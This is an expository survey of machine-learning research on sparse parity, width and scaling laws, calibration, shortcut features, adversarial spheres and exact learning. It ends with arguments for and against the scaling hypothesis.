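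Very little data is enough to identify the right bits. A wrong set of bits predicts each label correctly with probability one half, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. With 51 input bits, four of which matter, there are 249,900 possible sets, and after 25 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is less than 1%.

Unlike elimination, gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to lower the loss, and on parity a partly correct answer is no better than a guess. For example, predicting the label from the parity of three of the four bits is right only half the time.

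*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that the first gradient nonetheless contains a faint signal. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the hidden bits, and consider a single ReLU unit with equal weights on all inputs. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on an input bit is the average of the label times that bit, counting only examples in which most bits are +1. If the bit is one of the four hidden ones, multiplying it by the label cancels it and leaves the product of the other three. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of five bits. Both products correlate very weakly with whether most bits are +1, but the product of three correlates slightly more strongly.

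The table shows this calculation for 51 input bits. The last column gives the number of examples needed to shrink the random error in the average to the size of the signal. Reliable detection requires several times as many examples.

| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Examples that identify the set with 99% certainty | First gradient on a hidden bit | Examples needed to see that gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
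| 2 | 1,275 | 17 | 0.056 | 160 |
| 4 | 249,900 | 25 | 0.0011 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 18 million | 31 | 0.00007 | 93 million |

In general, the number of examples needed to detect the signal grows as n^(k−1). Doubling the length of the input multiplies that number by 8 when four bits matter and by 32 when six do. Training in many small steps does not avoid steep growth either. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound that applies to gradient descent on any network design. If the gradients contain a fixed amount of noise, the number of steps must grow as n raised to a power proportional to k.

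Other methods can be much faster than gradient descent when the labels have no noise. Each example is then a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a computer can solve for the hidden bits from about 60 examples when n is 51, regardless of how many bits matter. This method fails with even a little label noise, and in 2022 researchers believed that the number of steps would then grow for every method much as it does for gradient descent.

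Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, with two to four hidden bits. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Most of the error curves stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The weights on the hidden bits were already growing steadily before the drop. A researcher who stops training before then will measure about 50% accuracy and may wrongly conclude that the network can't learn the task.

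The flat stretch also has a downhill path out. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses the parity of all n bits in a network built as a tree. It proves that the loss has no bad local minima of a certain kind, but also that gradient descent cannot learn parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. The downhill path from a half-learned state is so flat at its start that training barely moves.

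### How a wider network can help

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes width as a parallel search. Each hidden unit starts with random weights, and some happen to start with most of their weight on the bits that matter. Those units need far fewer examples to pick out the right bits.

Suppose the label depends on four of 51 input bits, and each unit starts with connections to only 10 of the 51. About one unit in 1,200 is then connected to all four. For that unit, training has to pick out the four from 10 bits instead of 51, which cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 130. A network with 100 units will probably have no such unit, while one with 10,000 units will have about eight.

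Edelman and colleagues also prove a lower bound that treats these resources as partly interchangeable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training can succeed on every parity with probability δ only if

parameters × steps × examples > (δ/2) × number of possible sets.

Exceeding the bound doesn't guarantee success, but a developer short of one resource may be able to make up for it with another. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a network with a ready-made group of units for every set of k − 1 bits can identify the right parity from a single, fairly imprecise gradient. For four hidden bits out of 51, the network needs 83,300 units.

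Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity about 200,000 times, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 hidden units and the training set from 100 to a million examples. They found only benefits from width. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. When data was barely sufficient, some networks showed *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but predicts new ones correctly only much later. At some widths, more data made success less likely, but this effect disappeared in wider networks.

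Franco and colleagues report the opposite result, in which the larger network got worse with more data. The two problems differ in relevant ways. The one-feature problem has no hidden combination of inputs for a wide network to learn, and a quarter of its labels go against the more likely class.

Widening a network has limits as a remedy. In one of Barak and colleagues' experiments, with three hidden bits out of 40 and fresh examples at every step, adding units sped up training at first, but the gains levelled off. Edelman and colleagues also tested wide networks on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data. Accuracy nearly always improved with width, even on small samples, and some of the networks beat tuned random forests. They describe these comparisons as preliminary.

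### Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth law

Michaud and colleagues' network learned each of 500 parity subtasks abruptly, but the average learning curve was smooth. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this mathematically in a simplified model.

In this model, task number i appears in the data with frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)). The model's output on each task is the correct parity multiplied by two adjustable numbers, a and b. While both are small, each grows slowly because its gradient is proportional to the other. As they grow, they speed each other up until their product reaches the right value and the growth stops. Each task therefore has an S-shaped learning curve, which rises at a time inversely proportional to the task's frequency. If α is 0.6, the fifth task takes 13 times as long to learn as the first.

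After T steps, the model has learned the tasks whose frequency is above roughly 1/T. The average loss therefore falls as T^(−α/(α+1)), by the same calculation as in Hutter's model.

Compute here is the number of tasks the model has room for, N, times the number of training steps. It is best spent by training just long enough to learn the Nth task, which takes about N^(α+1) steps, so compute is about N^(α+2). The loss is then proportional to N^(−α), or compute to the power −α/(α+2). With α = 0.4, the loss falls with an exponent of 0.29 in steps and 0.17 in compute.

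Real networks have to discover the parities for themselves. Nam and colleagues therefore adjusted their model to match a two-layer network trained on a single task, with three hidden bits out of 32. With gradient descent, this network needed about 800 examples, roughly 40 times the 19 that would identify the bits with 99% certainty. It also needed four hidden units, although three can represent the rule. The adjusted model predicted fairly well when a network trained on five tasks would learn each of the other four. But the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning a task once it had started, and the number of units it needed to learn the rarer tasks varied a lot between runs.

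*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measured the smoothing on a similar set of parity tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median task.

The exponent of a scaling law depends on training as well as the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that changing two settings of Adam changed the exponents for both training steps and parameters on the multitask parity problem. If this also holds for other tasks, a difference between two measured exponents may be due to the optimiser.

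### Weights written without training

If gradient descent is the obstacle, choosing the weights another way should help. Garrido Merchán (2026) tested this with language models in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received a table of labelled rows and the layout of a network with eight hidden ReLU units. It had to write out every weight as a number, without running code or testing the network before submitting it.

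One of the tasks was a continuous form of *XOR*, the parity of two bits. Four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. Garrido Merchán rotated, stretched and shifted the points so that the class boundaries could not be inferred from the axes. The language model found the four centres and the two lines that separate them. If p and q are a point's positions relative to those lines, the class depends on whether p·q is positive, which happens exactly when |p + q| is larger than |p − q|. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units are enough.

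The written network classified all 120 test rows correctly. Networks of the same design, trained with Adam from 20 random starts, averaged 96.6% accuracy, or about four errors each.

With so few test rows, this is weak evidence of a real difference. If a trained network makes four errors where the written one makes none, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. The perfect score also includes some luck. Because the clusters overlap slightly, even the Bayes classifier is only 98.8% accurate and would get all 120 rows right about 23% of the time. The best of the other methods fitted to the same data made one error.

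The comparison was also uneven because the language model started with information that gradient descent lacked. It had written the program that generated the tasks, so it had the information that one of them was a parity problem, though not how the points were rotated or scaled. Three other language models, which had no part in writing the tasks, scored between 63% and 93% on XOR.

Written weights did much worse than trained ones on some tasks. In one regression problem, the true rule was a sum of three ReLU units, which the eight-unit network could represent exactly. The network trained with Adam explained 86% of the variation in the test data, while the one with weights written by Claude Opus 5 explained 51%, because Claude had looked for bends parallel to the axes and the real ones ran diagonally.

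## Can accuracy be high while the distribution is learned wrongly?

A network can reach the Bayes error and still learn the wrong distribution. On the one-feature problem, a model that always gives the likelier class a probability of 0.99 has the best possible accuracy. Raising that probability to 0.9999 leaves the accuracy unchanged but roughly doubles the log loss, to 2.3 nats. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, because a quarter of the examples have the less likely label.

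A model can learn the right probabilities without using the feature that determines the label. Suppose the dataset also records a second number, z, which is always a copy of x. A network that uses z and ignores x can reach a log loss of 0.5 nats, the lowest possible. If z later becomes random, the network's accuracy drops to 50% and its log loss rises to 1 nat. Collecting more data in which z equals x wouldn't help detect this fault, because a network that uses x makes the same predictions on that data.

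### Do larger networks become overconfident?

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that image networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Making one network design deeper or wider substantially increased its calibration error on CIFAR-100. The table compares four designs on the same photographs.

| Network (number of layers) | Calibration error (percentage points) | After temperature scaling |
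|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5) | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet (40) | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| Wide ResNet (32) | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| ResNet (110) | 16.5 | 1.3 |

Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. On new images, some of those near-certain answers are wrong, and each one adds a lot to the log loss. In one 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images rose.

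More training images should reduce this kind of overconfidence, since training also penalizes it once the network can no longer fit them all. *Temperature scaling* takes much less effort. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, T, chosen on held-out examples, before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. For the 0.99 model on the one-feature problem, the best T is about 4.2, which turns 0.99 into 0.75.

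Later studies did not find a general trend toward overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images but better calibrated on corrupted or unusual ones. Differences between families mattered more than size, and some of the newest families were both accurate and well calibrated. Pretraining on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

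A few years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tended to be underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older and less accurate vision transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error to 1.6 points, but on badly corrupted images it made the calibration of another new model, EVA, worse. Alnemari and colleagues found that their smallest networks were the best calibrated. Together, these results suggest that a model's design and training method affect calibration at least as much as its size does.

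A model can also be well calibrated on single labels without matching the distribution of labels people give. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared corrected probabilities with the judgments of many people on each item. On one set of sentence pairs, the squared error remaining after correction rose with model size, from 0.045 to 0.053. The trend reversed on a second set, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

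### Calibration in language models

Even small language models can be well calibrated when their confidence is measured over the meanings of their answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated from 0.5 billion parameters upward when they answered directly. Their calibration error did not depend on their accuracy.

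The proposed explanation relies on log loss. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence there would lower its loss. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Two changes remove these conditions, and both often spoiled calibration in the experiments:

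- Post-training that rewards preferred answers no longer minimises log loss. It usually made models overconfident.
- With step-by-step reasoning, a model can't predict its final answer before it starts. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the 50 samples, so the models were underconfident.

The results are different when researchers ask a model to state its confidence in words. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model and task. Larger models looked better calibrated only because their accuracy rose toward that range. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons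 and got worse in 7.

Small errors can also accumulate as a model generates text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's average uncertainty while it generates text with its log loss on real text. The two should be equal if the model has learned the distribution correctly. The gap between them was similar at all model sizes for ordinary text, but for computer code it shrank as models got larger.

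### Reproducing label frequencies instead of the likeliest label

A network can also make the opposite mistake and match the label frequencies while getting individual decisions wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. They trained a large image network until it fitted every training label. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects, even though the labels had never identified which animals were cats. The relabelling had little effect on how it classified other animals.

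With these labels, the most accurate classifier would call every cat an animal, since 70% of cats carry that label. The network instead behaved as if it picked each cat's label at random, with the same frequencies as in these labels. This raises the overall error rate only slightly, because cats make up a tenth of the photographs. On test labels with the same noise, the best classifier is wrong on 3% of all images, and one that copies the frequencies is wrong on 4.2%.

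Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that interpolating classifiers reproduce the label frequencies within any group that the same kind of network could learn to recognise from the same amount of data. They also observe this pattern in decision trees and kernel methods, and prove it for the nearest-neighbour rule. The pattern can hold even when accuracy is poor. AlexNet, an early image network, gets only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs right, but it labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%.

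Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect such networks to approach the Bayes classifier as long as they keep fitting every label, even if data and model size grow together. The remedy is to avoid fitting the noise, for example by stopping training early.

### Shortcuts and minority groups

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, like z in the example above. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied two image tasks with shortcuts in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond hair from other hair, and hair colour was correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water.

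Blond men and waterbirds on land are rare in these datasets, so a network that relies on the shortcut can do well on average while failing on them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measured the error in the group where it was highest. They also *reweighted* the training loss so that each group counted equally in total, however few examples it had. Without reweighting, error on the worst group was high at every model size.

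With reweighting, larger models had lower average error but did worse on the rare groups. On CelebA, the error on the worst group was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training label. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fit every training label.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A small model can't memorise the rare examples, so it has to use a feature that works for all groups. A large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. They suggest that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

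Their artificial data set has 3,000 training examples, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of them, so a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the other 300. The features that really reflect the label are so noisy that even the best use of them alone gets about 16% wrong, which leaves roughly 480 examples to memorise. Relying on the shortcut therefore requires less memorisation. If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in the experiments the large models then did better on the worst group than all the small ones.

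Reweighting fails in large models because a model that already fits every example has almost no training loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this balanced subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. Stronger penalties on large weights also helped the rare groups but raised the average error.

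Collecting more data with the same mixture would not solve the problem if training minimises ordinary average loss. The best possible classifier for Sagawa's artificial distribution uses the shortcut as well:

| Rule | Error where the shortcut agrees with the label | Error where it disagrees | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule that uses all features | 1.8% | 54% | 7% |
| Best rule that ignores the shortcut | 16% | 16% | 16% |

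So a network that learned this distribution perfectly would still be wrong on more than half of the minority examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on such a correlation can lower the loss on new data from the same distribution. More data could help when combined with reweighting, once there are too many exceptions for the network to memorise.

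Networks may also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn. In 2020, Shah and colleagues called this *simplicity bias*. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the digits were shuffled across images. More images of this kind could not correct the bias, because using only the digit never caused an error.

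Pretraining does not reliably prevent shortcuts either. The Waterbirds models used features from a pretrained image network, and the larger models still relied on the background. Scale can improve robustness to other changes in the data, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge, and Minderer's results on corrupted images suggest the same for calibration. But a benefit on blurred photographs is weak evidence that scale will help a model recognize waterbirds on land.

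### Errors close to almost every point

Some faults are too rare for a random test set to reveal. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They do not overlap and the labels have no noise, so the Bayes error is zero.

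Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving each point along its sphere in whatever direction raised the loss. From a typical point on the inner sphere, they found an error at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

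High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Most of a sphere's surface in 500 dimensions lies near any circle that divides it in half, so even a small cap around one pole comes close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

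z(μ)/√n,

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The networks they tested came close to this bound, including one with 29 million parameters.

More data removed the errors from a simpler network that squares its inputs, but not from the ordinary network, which still had nearby errors after training on 50 million different points. The simpler network can represent the boundary exactly if its 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did, and the network made no errors. After training on one million, well over half of the coefficients were wrong, but their errors mostly cancelled, and the network still misclassified none of 20 million random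 points.

Minimizing log loss can move a network away from a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with correct coefficients, further training lowered its average loss but caused it to misclassify some points within 1,000 steps.

Replies to the paper looked for better methods on the same spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a feature from the distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so the distance indicates the class. A simple classifier that uses this feature is almost perfect even against small, deliberate changes to the input. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) turns any accurate classifier into one with guaranteed resistance to small changes, although on the spheres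 the changes it tolerates are smaller than the theoretical optimum.

*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses a case where a trained network misclassifies every point in a dataset that has the same distribution as fresh data. The dataset is made by moving each training point straight across to the other sphere. The paper examines whether this failure comes from the peculiar dataset or from a deeper problem with neural networks.

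The spheres may be a poor guide to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of 1.3. Its errors were therefore much closer than the geometry of the data required, and better training could move them farther away even if the error rate stayed the same.

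### Rules that must hold for every input

When a task follows an exact rule, as arithmetic does, a learner that makes even one rare kind of error has learned the wrong rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary statistical learning, which aims for a low average error, with *exact learning*, which requires the right answer on every valid input.

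In their main example, the input is two numbers of m binary digits each. One rule outputs yes if the first number is greater than the second, and the other outputs yes if it is greater or equal. Both rules are linear, and each outputs yes about half the time. They differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−m) for random inputs.

With 20 digits, a tie occurs about once in a million examples. A network that learned the wrong rule would be wrong on every tie and still have an accuracy of 99.9999%. Without a tie in the training data, no learner can determine which rule produced the labels. More random data would eventually include one, but the number of examples needed doubles with each extra digit and reaches about 10^15 at 50 digits.

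A learner could succeed on one of the two rules by favouring it from the start. György and colleagues prove that common methods can't favour either rule if they treat the two labels alike, because swapping the labels and the order of the numbers turns one rule into the other. This result applies to multilayer perceptrons trained by gradient descent from symmetric random weights.

A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen than when they are random. For a linear classifier that maximises the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples always teaches the exact rule, where d is the number of input digits. For two 20-digit numbers, d is 40, so the set has at most 82 examples. The right set depends on the learner, and György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly with so few.

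The paper's theorems don't establish its conclusion that exact learning is essential for general intelligence. They limit what a learner can infer from random labelled examples, but a system could also read a statement of the rule or have a separate program check its answers. The paper's examples of language models failing at simple reasoning come from 2025 or earlier, and the theorems don't depend on them.

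### Training data that misses part of the real distribution

Ties were possible but rare in the example of the two numbers. In other problems, the training data can never contain certain inputs. Suppose every training example in the one-feature problem has x below 0.5. Always answering B is then optimal on the training distribution, with an error of 25%. Its error on the full interval is 50%, but more examples from the lower half would not reveal this.

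*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies this problem for synthetic training data. It assumes that the correct label probabilities at each input are the same for synthetic and real data, so only the distribution of inputs differs. If the synthetic distribution covers the real one well enough, error on real data falls as the synthetic sample grows, as it would in ordinary learning.

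If some real inputs lie outside the region that the synthetic data can reach, a flexible network can be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong on nearly all of those inputs. Even infinite synthetic data can't rule this out. It can happen even when the two distributions are very close together, because a flexible network can change its answer abruptly over a tiny distance. The network is guaranteed to classify those real inputs correctly only if neither its output nor the true probabilities can change too quickly, and the inputs are close enough to correctly classified synthetic ones.

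To test whether such a network could exist for realistic images, the researchers used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. They then trained a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. In the most extreme case, its error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones, so testing it only on synthetic images would not have revealed the problem.

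Ordinary training did not produce anything like this. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, and designs that did better on synthetic test images usually did better on real ones too. For one generator, error on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones. Yet a separate network could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two barely overlap. The good results therefore depended on how the networks generalised beyond their training data, and only testing on real images could confirm them.

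## Do failures on small tasks count against the scaling hypothesis and forecasts built on it?

Most of the failures described so far happened on narrow data, such as a single feature, a small table, or bird photographs whose background usually indicates the label. The strong scaling hypothesis is about large networks trained on huge amounts of varied data. Gwern's argument for it even implies that networks will often do badly on narrow problems.

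### Why easy data may teach a network little

Gwern describes a large network as containing a vast number of small candidate solutions. He calls neural networks "lazy" because training first finds the solutions that are simplest to represent, which memorise examples or use superficial features. On a small or uniform dataset, such a solution may have a low loss, so further training changes little.

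Addition shows how varied data could change this. A table with the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and each extra digit makes it 100 times larger, while the rule for carrying digits stays the same size. A network trained on a few thousand sums can store them all, but no network can store every sum that appears or is implied in internet text. At some point, learning the rule becomes an easier way to lower the loss than storing more sums. Gwern expects the network to switch to the rule at that point, perhaps abruptly.

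As evidence, Gwern cites video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at other levels, but agents trained on thousands began to solve new ones.

For text, Gwern sketches what a model has learned at each level of loss:

| Log loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing |
| 5 | how often each letter occurs |
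| 3 to 4 | which words exist |
| below 3 | which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | how to write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | how to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | as much as people know when they predict text |

The later gains in loss look tiny. In one of Gwern's examples, a 73-character sentence about Janelle and ice cream, the model has to choose between "he" and "she". Guessing instead of knowing the answer adds one bit to the loss, which is only 0.014 bits per character when averaged over the sentence. Gwern concludes that the last small improvements in loss require the most understanding, and that a model that predicts text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand.

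The one-feature problem has no such later stages, because 100 examples are enough for a suitable two-parameter model to learn 95% of what there is to learn. Gwern's argument therefore doesn't depend on networks doing well on this problem.

But laziness does not explain every failure on simple data. On the one-feature problem, a single threshold near 0.5 is both the most accurate solution and about the simplest useful one. Gwern's account therefore doesn't explain why a large network's accuracy would fall as the sample grows, as Franco and colleagues report. It better fits the case of the bird photographs, where the shortcut was easier to learn than the shape of the bird.

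### Does this protect the hypothesis from counterexamples?

If supporters can dismiss every failure by calling the task too simple, no small experiment can count against the strong hypothesis. But Gwern's explanation does make a testable prediction, which is that combining richer data with a larger network should reduce memorisation and reliance on shortcuts. The video games fit this prediction. It would be weakened if networks kept using a shortcut however varied their training data became.

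Sagawa and colleagues' results are mild evidence of that kind. Their larger bird classifiers still relied on the image background, despite using features from a network pretrained on other photographs. The pretraining data was narrow compared with a modern language model's, so a supporter of the hypothesis can fairly ask for a stronger test.

Gwern's broader claim is that networks learn better and more stably when the network, the compute, the data and the problem all grow. In the one-feature experiment, the network and the dataset grew but the problem stayed the same. If the decline in accuracy is real, it shows that bigger is not always better, but it doesn't refute Gwern's claim.

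Gwern also listed ways the argument could have turned out wrong, all of which researchers could have observed. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, or networks larger than anyone could build. The network design might have stopped improving, or networks might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern made one rough forecast, that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, would be solved by the time models had 10 trillion parameters.

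### Can either version be proved wrong?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak scaling hypothesis easy to falsify, because it is false if test loss stops falling while compute grows. They also specify that the exponent should lie between 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues had already measured an exponent of 0.050 for compute, which falsifies this version if the range is taken literally.

In practice, a flat curve rarely shows that the weak hypothesis is false, because a supporter can argue that the network was too small, the learning rate was badly chosen or the data was repeated too often. The hypothesis becomes easy to falsify only when someone specifies the formula, the training method and the range of sizes before training the larger model. Some specific scaling laws have failed such tests. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute, which contradicted Kaplan and colleagues'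 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data.

An extrapolation in Gwern's essay shows why the formula has to be specified. Using a power law without a constant, Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats. The two figures refer to different text and different tokens, so they are not strictly comparable, but the extrapolation probably went below what any model could reach. (Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3. That figure is in bits, while 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was only about a quarter.)

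Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if lower loss brings new abilities. They consider the strong version unfalsifiable because they define it to include sudden and unpredictable change. But they also cite evidence against sudden change. In a 2023 study by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, abrupt gains in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong. If rescoring can provide evidence against sudden change, at least that part of the strong version is testable.

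Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism also partly applies to Gwern's wording, but for a different reason. "Ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge" doesn't specify when, so a supporter can respond to every failure by asking for a larger network. The claim would be falsifiable if it included a task, a score, a kind of training data and a maximum amount of compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register such predictions before the experiment and use several measures of success.

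Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a language model. A person's scores on different reasoning tests tend to correlate, which is why psychologists infer a common ability. They argue that the high IQ scores reported for GPT-4 mean little because language models' scores do not correlate in this way. By the same reasoning, failing to learn sparse parity is weak evidence about general ability unless results on parity correlate with results on other tasks.

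### Would other methods also succeed at unlimited scale?

Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, written when GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT were current, collects reasons to doubt the scaling hypothesis. It is deliberately one-sided, and Skalse says none of the arguments strongly refutes the hypothesis.

The best objection to the argument for scaling concerns a lookup table that stores every passage in its training data together with the words that followed it. With enough data and memory, its loss would fall to the entropy of text, yet nobody expects a lookup table to become intelligent in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible passages of ten tokens, while Chinchilla trained on about 10^12 tokens. The argument for scaling therefore depends on networks reaching a low enough loss with an achievable amount of data and compute. Scaling laws help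 to estimate how much data and compute a given loss requires, but they don't specify how low the loss has to be.

Skalse also points out that even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word. If so, matching people at prediction isn't enough for human-level reasoning. This weakens Gwern's use of human performance as a target, although Gwern's figure for people is a log loss and Skalse's comparison uses accuracy. A commenter added that people may predict what a text will mean better than they predict its exact wording.

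Skalse's own example of a failure on a simple task is a fully connected network that has to copy a binary number from its input to its output. If all the training examples are odd, they all end in 1, so a network that copies the other digits but always outputs 1 in the last place makes no training errors and gets every even number wrong. Collecting more odd numbers does not help, because none of them ends in 0. Skalse blames the network design, because a fully connected network has no simple way to represent "copy every digit". A design that applies the same weights at every position could learn the last digit's rule from the other digits.

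Other arguments in the post are warnings about extrapolation. Decision trees get about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Skalse says they cannot reach 99%. Similarly, a longer ladder always gets you closer to the moon, but nobody can build one that reaches it. The analogy doesn't establish whether language models have such a limit.

Skalse also doubts that neural networks can represent facts in the structured way that reasoning seems to require, or keep learning without forgetting. One reply was that similar arguments would imply that people lack general intelligence, since they forget things too. Skalse answered that brains do not start from a blank slate and learn by gradient descent. Some of the post's evidence is out of date, such as its example of GPT-3 showing an impressive ability without understanding because it could play chess but not solve a maze described in words. Smith (2026), in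 *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, summarises an expert panel's finding that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, both once thought beyond its reach.

### What "scaling breaks down" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different observations, which count against different claims.

| Observation | What it counts against | What to check first |
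|---|---|---|
| The reducible loss departs from its power law | the weak hypothesis | network size, repeated data, tuning and the estimate of irreducible loss |
| The loss keeps falling, but a task doesn't improve | the strong hypothesis, for that task | the scoring, the highest possible score and whether the training data cover the task |
| Loss and task scores improve, but the gains cost too much | forecasts of spending and timing | whether better algorithms or cheaper chips will lower the cost |

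The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in 2022 that scaling could end because of a shortage of data, a shortage of compute, or tasks that do not improve with scale. Either shortage would make further gains unaffordable or impossible to attempt, but would not show that loss departs from the predicted curve. As an example of tasks that do not improve with scale, Marcus cited a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to infer that answering "I wore gloves" to "Did you leave fingerprints?" means no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference.

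Marcus suggested that a ceiling near 80% on even one important task might defeat the hypothesis, but the best score so far doesn't establish a ceiling. People may also disagree about what an indirect answer implies, which would put the highest possible score below 100%. Without an estimate of that limit, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 19.4% is excess error.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that graphs with logarithmic axes make progress look better than it is. A straight line on such a graph falls steadily, but each step to the right multiplies the compute required. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The weak hypothesis predicts these diminishing returns, so they cannot count against it.

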